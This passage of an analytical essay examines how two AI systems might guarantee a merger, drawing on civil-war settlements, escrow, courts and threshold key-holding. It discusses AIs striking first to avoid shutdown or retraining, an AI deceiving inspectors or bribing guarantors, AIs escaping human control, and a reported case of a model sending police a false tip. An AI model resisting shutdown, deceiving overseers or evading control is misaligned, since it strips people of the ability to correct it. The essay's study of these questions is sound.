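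"C will pursue the 60-40 compromise" has no such definition. A and B would have to specify what counts as success for each of them in every situation C might bring about, including ones neither has imagined. They would also need a mathematical account of how C's choices affect the world. If C is a neural network, they would have to say which property of its billions of numbers amounts to having a goal, and nobody knows how to do that. Better theorem provers do not solve this, because A and B still lack a precise statement to prove. A successor written as a readable program, with its goals in one place, might be easier to specify, though A and B would still have to describe the world it acts in.

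Proof-carrying contracts avoid the problem because nobody has to look inside the agent. A and B could try the same approach by putting C in an Airlock, where it would have to prove before each action that the division of resources stayed at 60-40. This might work for a register of who owns which chips. But the Airlock would have to check every action C took for as long as C existed, and someone would have to describe in advance everything those actions might cause. That is feasible for booking a hotel but much harder for building a factory or designing another AI. C could also obey the rule as written and still cheat one side, for example by giving A its full 40 percent of the chips but only the slowest ones.

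## Human courts and governments as guarantors of agreements with AI systems

An escrow program can return a deposit, but it can't make B pay for damage that B does elsewhere. Courts routinely make people and companies pay for such damage, but they can't do this with AI systems, because the law treats an AI as property, which can't sign a contract, own money or sue. Several authors have proposed ways around this, mostly for deals between AIs and people.

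### Rights to contract, own property and sue

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people would be safer if capable AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. They start with a company that owns an AI whose goals differ from its own. The company would gain by switching the AI off or retraining it. The AI expects this, so it has reason to attack first. They model this as another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing.

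Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted is not much better. The more generous the right is, the more people give up by honoring it, so the AI has reason to think they will eventually withdraw it. The right also works only for some payoffs. The AI needs more than the 1,000 it could get from fighting, and people need more than the 3,000 they could get from leaving it alone. If a lone attacker could win only 3,999, there would not be enough to satisfy both.

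Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each get 3 from a trade. Without a court, the buyer could take the goods, refuse to pay and get 5. The seller therefore refuses to deal, and each side gets only 1. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. An AI might exchange a vaccine formula for computing time and then keep trading. At 3 per trade, each side has gained more after 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

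This result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and AIs may place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth even 0.06 percent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to no more than 5,000. Larger trades would help, but would also be more tempting to break.

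People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even to an AI that is better than them at everything. An AI short of chips could hire people to maintain its servers and save the chips for its own goals. But an AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that people live on.

Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not let people and AIs simply promise not to attack each other. If an AI broke that promise and won, there might be no court left to sue in. A merger includes a promise of this kind, since A has to rely on B not to attack during the vulnerable period.

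### Lending an AI someone who can sue

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a scheme that does not require new rights. The core idea came from a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. A company wants its AIs to work safely and usefully for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and offers to reward them later. The scheme works as follows:

1. The AIs name several people whom they trust to keep a promise, preferably in different countries.
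2. The company signs a separate contract with each person. The person agrees to recommend publicly that the AIs work for the company, because a valid contract needs obligations on both sides.
3. The company agrees to pay each person on two conditions: that the AIs kept their side of the deal, and that they would spend the money acceptably.
4. Each person promises the AIs to spend the money as they ask.
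5. If the company refuses to pay, the person can sue, and promises to spend any settlement in the same way.

The AIs sign nothing, and a court would enforce the company's promise to each person but not that person's promise to the AIs. Nardo came to think that the scheme's credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from the law.

The proposal does not set a payment date. One reader argued that nobody should pay until society can reliably detect dangerous AIs, and that the people named in the contracts could judge when that is. Nardo also wants to delay handing over large resources, but would make small payments sooner, such as giving $100 to a charity at an AI's request, to set a precedent.

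An AI may also doubt that the contracts exist, since the company can control everything the AI reads. Nardo has no clever solution, but thinks an AI that moves freely around the internet would be harder to fool. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* that institutions adopt a policy that would let AIs recognise an honest offer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes that people would have to offer better terms to make up for an AI's doubts.

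Some readers opposed the whole idea. One feared that it would make blackmail more credible and that people would end up owing most to the AIs best at manipulating them.

### When both parties are AIs

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs with legal rights would gain protection from one another as well as from people. A reader of Nardo's post doubted that human judges applying human law would be impartial between an AI and a person. Courts might be fairer in a dispute between two AIs because judges would have less reason to take sides, though they might favour an AI that belonged to a company from their own country.

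*Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist, comparable to a person's right to bodily integrity. Taken literally, this would prevent A from signing its weights and computing power over to C, and a court might have to declare the merger void.

Salib and Goldstein's main remedy, a long series of small trades, does not fit a merger, which is one enormous trade that the parties cannot repeat. A and B could instead trade computing time and research for years under a court's protection, while each kept its own machines. This would benefit both but make a merger harder to arrange, because a side that does better without merging accepts less risk of betrayal.

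A completed merger also leaves no injured party to sue. If C departs from the 60-40 compromise, it wrongs A, which no longer exists. Nardo and Weil's idea could help here. Before the merger, A and B could each choose several people, and the company that legally owned C's data centres could sign contracts with them. Those people could sue on A's behalf after the merger. They would first have to discover that C had broken the agreement, and C would have to be too weak to defy the judgment.

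The same people could do little about the handover itself. They don't control B, and they could not pay for A's data centres if B stole them.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) identifies another difficulty with agreements about wealth that advanced AI has yet to create. In most common-law countries, a party generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet. An escrow agent also cannot hold wealth that has yet to be created. A and B might be dividing mostly future resources, like the regions of space that the AIs divide in the Consensus-1 scenario.

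Forethought also contrasts private parties, who can turn to courts, with great powers such as the United States and China, which have no stronger authority above them. B could move from the first group to the second within an hour. At noon it might still be weaker than the government that guaranteed the merger, but it might not be once it has A's data centres.

### What governments can offer

Thompson (2025) points out in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that people and AIs, much like people who live without a state, have no third party to enforce agreements between them. But people could be the third party that enforces a deal between two AIs.

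Human courts and governments still have considerable means of enforcement. Thompson's list of punishments includes fines, limits on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond. A government can impose these as long as it controls the land under the data centres, the power lines that supply them and the trade in chips. Salib and Goldstein add that people could prepare to disable the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, and that doing so might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

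A punishment can deter betrayal even if it does not always work. Suppose a government could cut off all of B's electricity after a betrayal, so that B lost the 90 it had gained in the payoff example. Betrayal brings B only 40 more than keeping the agreement, so a 45 percent chance of the shutoff working would be enough to deter it. However, cutting the power would not bring A back, and B could weaken the threat by building its own power plants.

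Human institutions also have a long record, which the other candidates lack. UN missions have often helped to keep the peace after civil wars, though some have failed badly. Algeria completed its exchange without using force. Nardo suggests that AIs can learn how far to trust people from the many examples spread through their training data, which would be hard to fake. A and B could therefore judge a court by its past decisions, although none of those decisions involved parties like them.

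Slow legal change is partly an advantage, because a government is unlikely to repeal a legal guarantee within an hour. But lawmakers would have to start early, and Salib and Goldstein urge them to act before dangerous AIs appear. They also expect people to override AIs' rights if some AIs do something frightening. A government alarmed by B's attack might therefore shut down A as well.

A government would probably also use AI agents to carry out its guarantee. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that AIs willing to break the law would make it harder to trust commitments made before advanced AI arrives. An AI system relying on the guarantee would need to know that the government's agents would obey a court order to protect it.

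### Where human guarantors fall short

People can be slow to notice what an AI has done. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic, its developer, took more than two months to find out. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

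This is a single case, and inspectors at a merger would know which hour to watch. But B would also try to deceive them, and A could lose everything within that hour.

Like any guarantor of a merger, a government would have to decide beforehand how to respond, for instance by authorising a power cut that sensors would trigger. Legal rights for AIs might complicate this. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would permit an off-switch even for AIs with rights, alongside procedures to protect them. If those procedures required a hearing before each shutdown, B would finish its attack before the hearing began, so the law would have to allow the shutdown first and the hearing afterwards.

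Understanding C's goals would be harder for a court. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that people could not recognise when a proposal from much smarter AIs would cheat them. If that is right, no judge could certify that C has the agreed goals. A government could still certify simpler facts, such as whether the agreed program is running at every site and whether B has surrendered its buildings. It could ask other AIs for advice about C, but it would have to trust those AIs too.

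A guarantor must be willing to use force as well as able to. In Thompson's model, people punish an AI that steals from them only if punishing it would harm them less than letting the theft stand. When B steals from A, people may lose little, but switching off B's data centres could interrupt services that hospitals and banks rely on. If people would lose 10 from the theft and 30 from the shutdown, B can expect them to do nothing. They would have more reason to act if B's victory also endangered them.

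Forethought describes how an actor could make such threats more believable by giving the decision to AI systems that will retaliate even when retaliation no longer makes sense. A government could give such systems control of its off-switch before the handover began, but a false alarm might then cut off the hospitals before anyone could intervene.

### Should people help at all?

A government that could guarantee a merger might still have good reasons to refuse.

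The main reason for courts and governments to help is that A and B might otherwise go to war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between two evenly matched sides destroys a fifth of all resources. If A and B fought, people would suffer much of the damage and get none of the winnings.

Guaranteeing a merger could also give people influence over its terms. If A and B need a government's guarantee, the government can ask for something in return, such as land and energy reserved for people, or the right to inspect C. If the government refuses to act as guarantor, A and B might build their own enforcer, as in the Consensus-1 scenario, and settle the terms without consulting people.

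The main reason for courts and governments to refuse to guarantee a merger is that rivalry between AIs may protect people. Thompson compares a world where people can move between superintelligent AIs with one where a single AI has trapped them. When people can move, an AI that takes too much drives them to its rivals and loses future income. Trapped people are worse off, though a patient AI would still leave them enough to keep producing. A merger of the last two rivals would leave people trapped with a single AI. It would also remove one rival's reason to watch the other and warn people about what it was doing.

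In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs of moderate power have reason to cooperate with people, because they would lose much by fighting and gain from trade. An AI that becomes powerful enough loses both reasons, and two AIs of moderate power might create such a system by merging. That would be worse than Thompson's second world, which is not a catastrophe, although competition offers no protection if it turns into war. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves without human oversight, and creating C would seem to call for the same caution.

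Any conditions that people set would also be hard to enforce. The government has leverage over A and B while they need its guarantee, but loses it once it lets C take control. If C is then too strong to punish, people are in A's position at noon, except that they have no guarantor. They should therefore insist on receiving whatever they can before the handover, and on keeping control of enough electricity and chip production to restrain C. A and B might object that this control would also let people interfere with C later.

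Forethought suggests limits on early agreements to reduce the harm from mistakes, including expiry dates and a cap on how much anyone can commit, perhaps 10 percent of their claim on future resources. With a similar cap on present resources, A and B could give C a tenth of their machines and remain rivals with the rest, while people studied how C behaved. An expiry date would be of little use in a full merger, because A and B would no longer exist to take anything back.

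Forethought prefers agreements that share power, partly because a world with a single ruler offers no way out and no alternative to compare it with. This is a reason to guarantee a truce or a division of resources between A and B rather than a merger. But a truce needs a guarantor for as long as both AIs survive, and people might not remain strong enough to provide one. A government might reasonably accept the risks of a merger if war were otherwise likely, but if A and B were already trading peacefully, it would have little reason to help create a system it might be unable to control.

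## What the cases share, and who guards the guarantor

The first four cases in this table happened. The other four are mainly designs, proposals and fiction, so for those the last column gives the weakest point instead of an outcome.

| Case | What the outsider held | Who could verify | Who could punish | Could a party reverse the step? | Outcome or weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-war settlements, 1940–1990 | Usually nothing | The guarantor and the parties | The guarantor, if it had troops | Hardly, after disarming | 6 of 6 guaranteed settlements lasted five years, against 2 of 11 others |
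| Angola and Rwanda | Nothing | UN observers and troops | Nobody in time | Only a side that had kept its army together | Both returned to war |
| Nepal | Nothing; each side locked up weapons and kept its own keys | UN monitors | Nobody | Yes, within minutes | No return to war, but a slow merger of the armies |
| Algiers Accords | Almost $8 billion | Algeria, and anyone watching the airport | Nobody, though the money could go back | The payment, until Algeria certified the hostages' departure | Exchange completed in a day; Iran later stopped refilling its bond |
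| Trusted hardware | Keys or secrets | Anyone who trusts the chip maker | Nobody | The program can return keys, but not captured machines | The chip maker, and whoever controls the building |
| Consensus-1 | Control of most AI chips | The AIs that build it | Consensus-1 | Only in the early stages | A builder could hide a bias in it |
| AI evaluators and proof checkers | Payment for one job | The evaluator or the proof checker | Usually nobody | Yes, until the verdict | Wrong or corrupt verdicts, and goals that nobody can define |
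| Courts and governments | Possibly a bond | Officials, for simple facts | The government, while it is stronger than the parties | Rarely, once an AI is gone | Slow, and perhaps too weak after a betrayal |

Holding and checking took little force in Algiers and Nepal, partly because a betrayed side could recover what it had put in. In Northern Ireland, the IRA could not recover its weapons, but the commission only had to witness the disarmament, and nobody relied on it to protect the IRA afterwards.

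Protecting a side that had disarmed usually took much more than the UN sent to Angola in 1991 or to Rwanda. But troop numbers alone did not decide the outcome. About 1,200 troops were enough in Zimbabwe, while up to 7,000 failed in Angola after 1994. In Sudan, little more than a promise was enough because the two sides shared power.

Information helped only when an action depended on it, as the payment to Iran did and the election in Angola did not.

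The AI designs divide the same way. Sealed chips, evaluators and escrow programs can hold and check things, but of the four designs, only Consensus-1 or a government might be able to stop B from breaking into A's data centres. But a guarantor strong enough to stop B is probably strong enough to rob both sides. Lebanon is the closest parallel in the civil-war record. Walter's two strongest guarantees there were hard to tell apart from settlements outsiders had imposed.

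### Guards for the guards

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. If the answer is a second set of guards, they need a third set, and so on without end. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, described several ways to stop this regress:

- A physical device can replace a guard. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. This assumes that the device works and that its maker was honest.
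- Some people will not take bribes. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" if they also have the power, money or standing to discipline others. This assumes that such people exist and that others can identify them.
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt guards. They have a reason to do so, because they are the people the guards protect. This assumes free elections and a public that finds out about the corruption.
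- Three guards can form a circle. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This assumes that being watched is enough to keep a guard honest.

Ambition can help too. Hurwicz told of an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt staff arrested, which advanced the officials' own careers. This doesn't require anyone to be especially virtuous, but someone outside the ring has to gain by exposing it.

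Most of these ideas have a counterpart among the eight cases. Nepal's sirens and sealed chips are physical devices. The scheme in which an AI names people it trusts to sue on its behalf depends on intervenors. The three AIs that design Consensus-1 watch one another in a circle, but a circle fails when its members collude, and two of these three are secret allies.

### Testing an inspector

A guard can also fail through laziness. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted it. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

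Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Airport officials test inspectors in a similar way by trying to smuggle fake weapons past them.

A and B could test an inspector of C in this way by mixing in sample programs with planted faults. Suppose inspecting a program carefully costs the inspector 1, and one program in ten has a planted fault. Rahman's formula pays 1.11 for correctly passing a sound program and 10 for catching a planted fault. An inspector that does the work earns an average of 2 per program, or 1 after deducting its effort. An inspector that passes everything unread also earns an average of 1, so slightly higher pay would make careful inspection the better choice.

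The payment for a catch grows as planted faults become rarer. If they are one in a hundred, the payment is 100, which A and B may not be able to afford. The inspector must also be unable to tell planted faults from real ones, or it could work hard only on the planted ones.

Taken literally, Ann's offer also makes Bob lose his wage if he reports a real theft on a night when Ann took nothing. The scheme depends on the tests having already deterred the thief. A and B would therefore have to investigate every reported fault and pay for reports of genuine ones as well.

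Collusion is a bigger weakness, as Rahman acknowledges. If B knows which programs contain planted faults, it can tell the inspector, and the inspector can then earn full pay without inspecting anything. A and B could each plant faults without telling the other, so neither could give the inspector the whole list.

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies what happens when each guard can make a secret deal with the next. Suppose a guard discovers a crime that carries a fine of 10. The criminal will pay up to 10 for silence, so the guard needs a reward of at least 10 for reporting it. But that reward also tempts the guard to invent crimes. If a second guard catches half of all false accusations, the fine for making one has to be at least 20. The first guard would then pay the second up to 20 for silence, so the second guard's reward has to be at least 20. By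 the same reasoning, the fine for a false accusation by the second guard has to be at least 40.

In this example the sums double at every link and exceed 10,000 after ten links. They may grow more slowly in the general case, but Strulovici proved that they have no upper limit. No society with a fixed budget can keep such a chain honest if guards care only about money, investigations sometimes fail and neighbours can bribe each other. Strulovici also doubts that Hurwicz's circle would work, because its members indirectly control their own guards, which makes it easy to collude.

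This result covers only one kind of chain and doesn't rule out every other arrangement. But it makes adding another layer of AI inspectors look like a poor answer to doubts about the first, unless at least one inspector has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on money.

### Guards who work for a fee

A Sicilian cattle breeder once explained why he and the butcher both paid a man called Peppe. Each knew the other wanted to cheat, so they needed a third person to make them agree. Peppe took 2 percent for information, and more if he also guaranteed the quality and the payment. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit, 2001) takes this story from a study of the mafia and uses it to model go-betweens who work for profit where no court can help.

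Such a go-between can take a fee from one customer and then a bribe from the other to let the cheating happen. In the model, what restrains the go-between is the prospect of future fees. Dixit's lecture notes *Economic Governance 2* (2007) reduce the result for a seller of information to two limits on the fee F. In the symbols of the payoff example, they are

i(t − m) ≤ F ≤ (m − s) − i(t − m),

where i is the rate at which everyone discounts the next deal, including the chance that they won't be around for it. Below the lower limit, the go-between gains more by selling out a customer than by keeping the customer's business. Above the upper limit, customers keep too little of the benefit to be worth staying honest for.

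With t at 90, m at 50 and s at 40, a rate of 10 percent allows any fee from 4 to 6. At 12.5 percent the only workable fee is 5, and at higher rates no fee works. A merger of the last two rivals is far beyond this limit, because there is no next deal.

An enforcer who punishes cheats is harder to keep honest than someone who only sells information. An enforcer who takes the bribe also avoids the cost and danger of carrying out the punishment, so the minimum fee is higher. The enforcer can also charge more. In Dixit's model, anyone who refuses to pay is shut out of all trade, so the fee can exceed the benefit the enforcer provides. If a guarantor could shut out A and B in the same way, it could charge each of them up to 50 for a merger that improves their position by only 10.

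High profits also attract rivals who want the enforcer's place, and an enforcer who expects to lose it soon has less reason to turn down a bribe. Dixit suggests that this may have happened in Russia in the 1990s. A and B therefore could not come to trust their guarantor simply by paying it more.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) study enforcers who share in the benefits of cooperation, for instance through taxes. If an enforcer fails to punish a cheat, everyone stops cooperating and the enforcer loses that income. This threat keeps the enforcer punishing cheats, assuming that people notice any failure to do so and that the enforcer cares enough about the future.

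Surprisingly, they find that when enforcers are effective, ordinary people do better not to punish the cheat as well by withdrawing their cooperation. Suppose an enforcer loses 30 by punishing a cheat, and continued cooperation is worth 50 to it. The enforcer will act. But if people had already responded to the cheating by cooperating less, so that future cooperation was worth only 20 to the enforcer, it would not. A and B should therefore choose a guarantor that would still have a lot to protect after B cheated. Belgium may have lacked this in Rwanda, where little of the peace agreement was left to save once the killing began.

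Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would stop enforcers from stealing, if people noticed a theft as readily as a failure to punish. The enforcer also has to care whether people keep cooperating. That is a reasonable assumption for a police force funded by taxes, but less so for a guarantor that has just taken two AIs' data centres and can run them itself.

### When a guarantor resists a bribe

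These ideas can be added to the payoff example. Suppose a guarantor has posted a bond G and expects future business worth W. If it takes a bribe, others catch it with probability r, and it then loses both. It resists as long as

r(G + W) > bribe.

B will pay up to 40, its gain from betrayal (t − m). The bond and the future business together have to be worth more than 50 if r is 0.8, more than 80 (everything A and B own while separate) if r is 0.5, and more than 800 if r is 0.05.

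A stands to lose 50 if B betrays it, so in principle it could outbid B. But A may never hear of B's offer, and after noon it has little left to offer. A guarantor could also invent an offer from B and demand 50 from A to refuse it.

The condition changes if the guarantor can seize everything. The merged resources are worth 100, so the temptation is 100 instead of 40, and the guarantor doesn't need B's help. With a 1 percent chance of punishment, the bond and future business would together have to be worth more than 10,000. If nobody is left who could punish the guarantor, r is zero and no bond is large enough. The guarantor might also take back the bond, unless it is held by someone the guarantor can't rob.

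Future business is no help at that point either, because a guarantor that owned most of the world's computing power would not need customers.

Thompson describes one restraint that could still apply even then. A powerful AI can't steal goods that people have not yet produced. If people threaten to produce only enough to live on, the AI does better by paying them in advance. A guarantor that wanted A's and B's future research might have a similar incentive to treat them well. But that incentive would not protect their data centres, which already exist.

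A and B could also look for a guarantor that can disable machines but not use them. Someone who controls only the electricity supply can ruin B's attack by switching off the supply, but gains no computing power from doing so. They could still demand money to leave the power on, but would have less to gain than a guarantor that could take over the machines.

### Five keepers instead of one

With threshold control, several holders share a power and a set number of them must agree to use it. A and B could divide their keys among five keepers so that any three could reconstruct them. A single corrupt keeper could then neither steal the keys nor withhold them.

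Suppose each keeper has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and each one's honesty is independent of the others'. A theft needs at least three corrupt keepers. The chance of exactly three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 percent,

because there are ten ways to choose three keepers out of five. Adding the chances of four and five gives 0.86 percent. If the keys require four keepers, the chance of theft falls to 0.05 percent. Either figure is well below the 4 percent risk that A can accept when it does well alone (s = 48).

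However, requiring four keepers makes it easier to block the release. Two keepers can block it by refusing, and the chance that at least two are corrupt is 8.1 percent. A blocked release could be almost as bad as a theft if A and B had already changed their locks and nobody could open them.

A and B could use different thresholds for different actions. Four keepers might have to agree to give the keys to C. After the deadline, any three could return the keys in encrypted copies that only the original owners could open. The chance of theft would stay at 0.05 percent. Two corrupt keepers could still cancel the merger, but it would take three to trap the keys permanently, which has a 0.86 percent chance of happening.

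These figures assume that corruption is random, but B would look for corrupt keepers. Its search could help A. If B doesn't know which keepers would take a bribe, and any honest one will report an offer, the first three it approaches must all be corrupt. The chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If B can find out beforehand which keepers are corrupt, its chance returns to 0.86 percent.

### Keepers that fail together

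All of this depends on the keepers being independent. If the five keepers are in five countries but use chips from the same maker, and there is a 2 percent chance that B knows a secret way into those chips, then there is a 2 percent chance that B can open all five at once, however many keepers are required. Using the same AI model for all five keepers is worse, since an argument or hidden flaw that corrupts one copy is likely to corrupt the others.

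| How the five keepers are related | Theft if three must agree | Theft if four must agree | Release blocked if four must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.86% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 2 percent chance of a shared flaw in their chips | 2.8% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Failures correlated at 0.56 | 6.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Copies of one AI model that fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The shared flaw makes theft more than 40 times as likely when four keepers must agree. The third row assumes that all five keepers behave alike in 56 percent of cases and independently in the rest. Other forms of correlation would give different numbers, but in this one A's risk rises above 4 percent whichever threshold it chooses.

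The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose correctly in 91 to 93 percent of cases. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula given earlier for panels of judges, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

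Among the six leading models tested, errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40), so choosing different companies did not solve the problem. The errors of leading models and smaller open models were much less correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to the six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel was right in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 93.3 percent for the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because the small models made more mistakes.

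*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among earlier models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A and B might likewise unknowingly choose two closely related keepers.

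A different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two models built to make decisions and reports correlated errors across the two kinds, though two decision models are too few to settle the matter.

All three studies measured correlations in mistakes, and nobody has measured whether AI keepers would take bribes together. The correlations could differ, because a difficult question can mislead honest judges in the same way, while a bribe has to appeal to what each keeper wants. But if B used a misleading argument instead of a bribe, the measured correlations would be directly relevant.

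Unlike a judge, a keeper of keys doesn't need to be clever. A bank vault, a court and a simple program can each hold a piece of a key and release it on an agreed signal. A and B can therefore choose very different keepers without losing accuracy, as long as the keepers don't all take that signal from the same AI.

### Limits on a guarantor's power

A and B could divide the four jobs of verifying, holding, releasing and punishing among different kinds of outsider. The Algiers Accords are the best precedent, because a false certificate from Algeria would not by itself have given Algeria the money held in London. In Northern Ireland, a second watchdog challenged the first one's findings about the IRA's weapons. A single body would have had little reason to challenge its own findings.

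If a theft needs both a corrupt verifier and a corrupt holder, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of theft is 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of them blocks an honest release is 19 percent. In Rwanda, the commander, UN headquarters, the Security Council and national governments each held part of the responsibility, and the division went badly wrong. A merger plan would have to settle beforehand what each outsider does if another fails to act.

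Dividing duties among separate AI agents is not enough if they all depend on the same infrastructure. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that different agents write the rules, do the work and judge the results. All three groups rely on the same blockchain and attested hardware, so a flaw in either could compromise all of them. Ruan works for the foundation that promotes this system, and the evidence for it is still thin.

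Another remedy is to limit how much the outsider holds at any time. Escrow for AI agents does this by holding only the payment for one job. If A and B handed over a tenth of their assets at a time, and the escrow agent released each tenth before receiving the next, the most B would pay for the agent's help at each step might fall from 40 to 4. At r = 0.5, a bond and future business worth just over 8 would be enough.

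That protects A and B from the escrow agent, but not from each other, so Walter's objection to disarming in stages still applies. Consensus-1 avoids the objection by accumulating all the machines itself, but then the limit no longer holds for the strongest party.

A fixed end date has a more mixed record. In the hostage exchange and in Zimbabwe, the outsider's task ended when a particular event occurred, but in Angola it ended on a set date, regardless of the state of the armies. In a merger, the guarantor's powers should therefore end when C is secure, with a deadline only as a fallback.

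An end date also leaves the guarantor with no future fees to lose, so its bond has to be larger. Something also has to make the guarantor leave on that date. Keys that stop working after an hour can do this for an escrow agent, but nothing similar would remove an enforcer that already runs on most of the world's chips.

The parties can also watch the guarantor themselves, as the Americans could in the hostage exchange and the Maoists at the UN's inspections. This raises r in the bribery condition and is cheaper than raising the bond.

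But watching a guarantor helps only if the watcher can still act on what it sees, as the Maoists could and the people sheltering with the Belgians in Kigali could not. If A has already given up every key when its guarantor takes a bribe, A can see the bribe but can't respond. A would need some power that it hands over last and that the guarantor can't take away sooner, such as a veto over the release or a switch that disables A's own machines.
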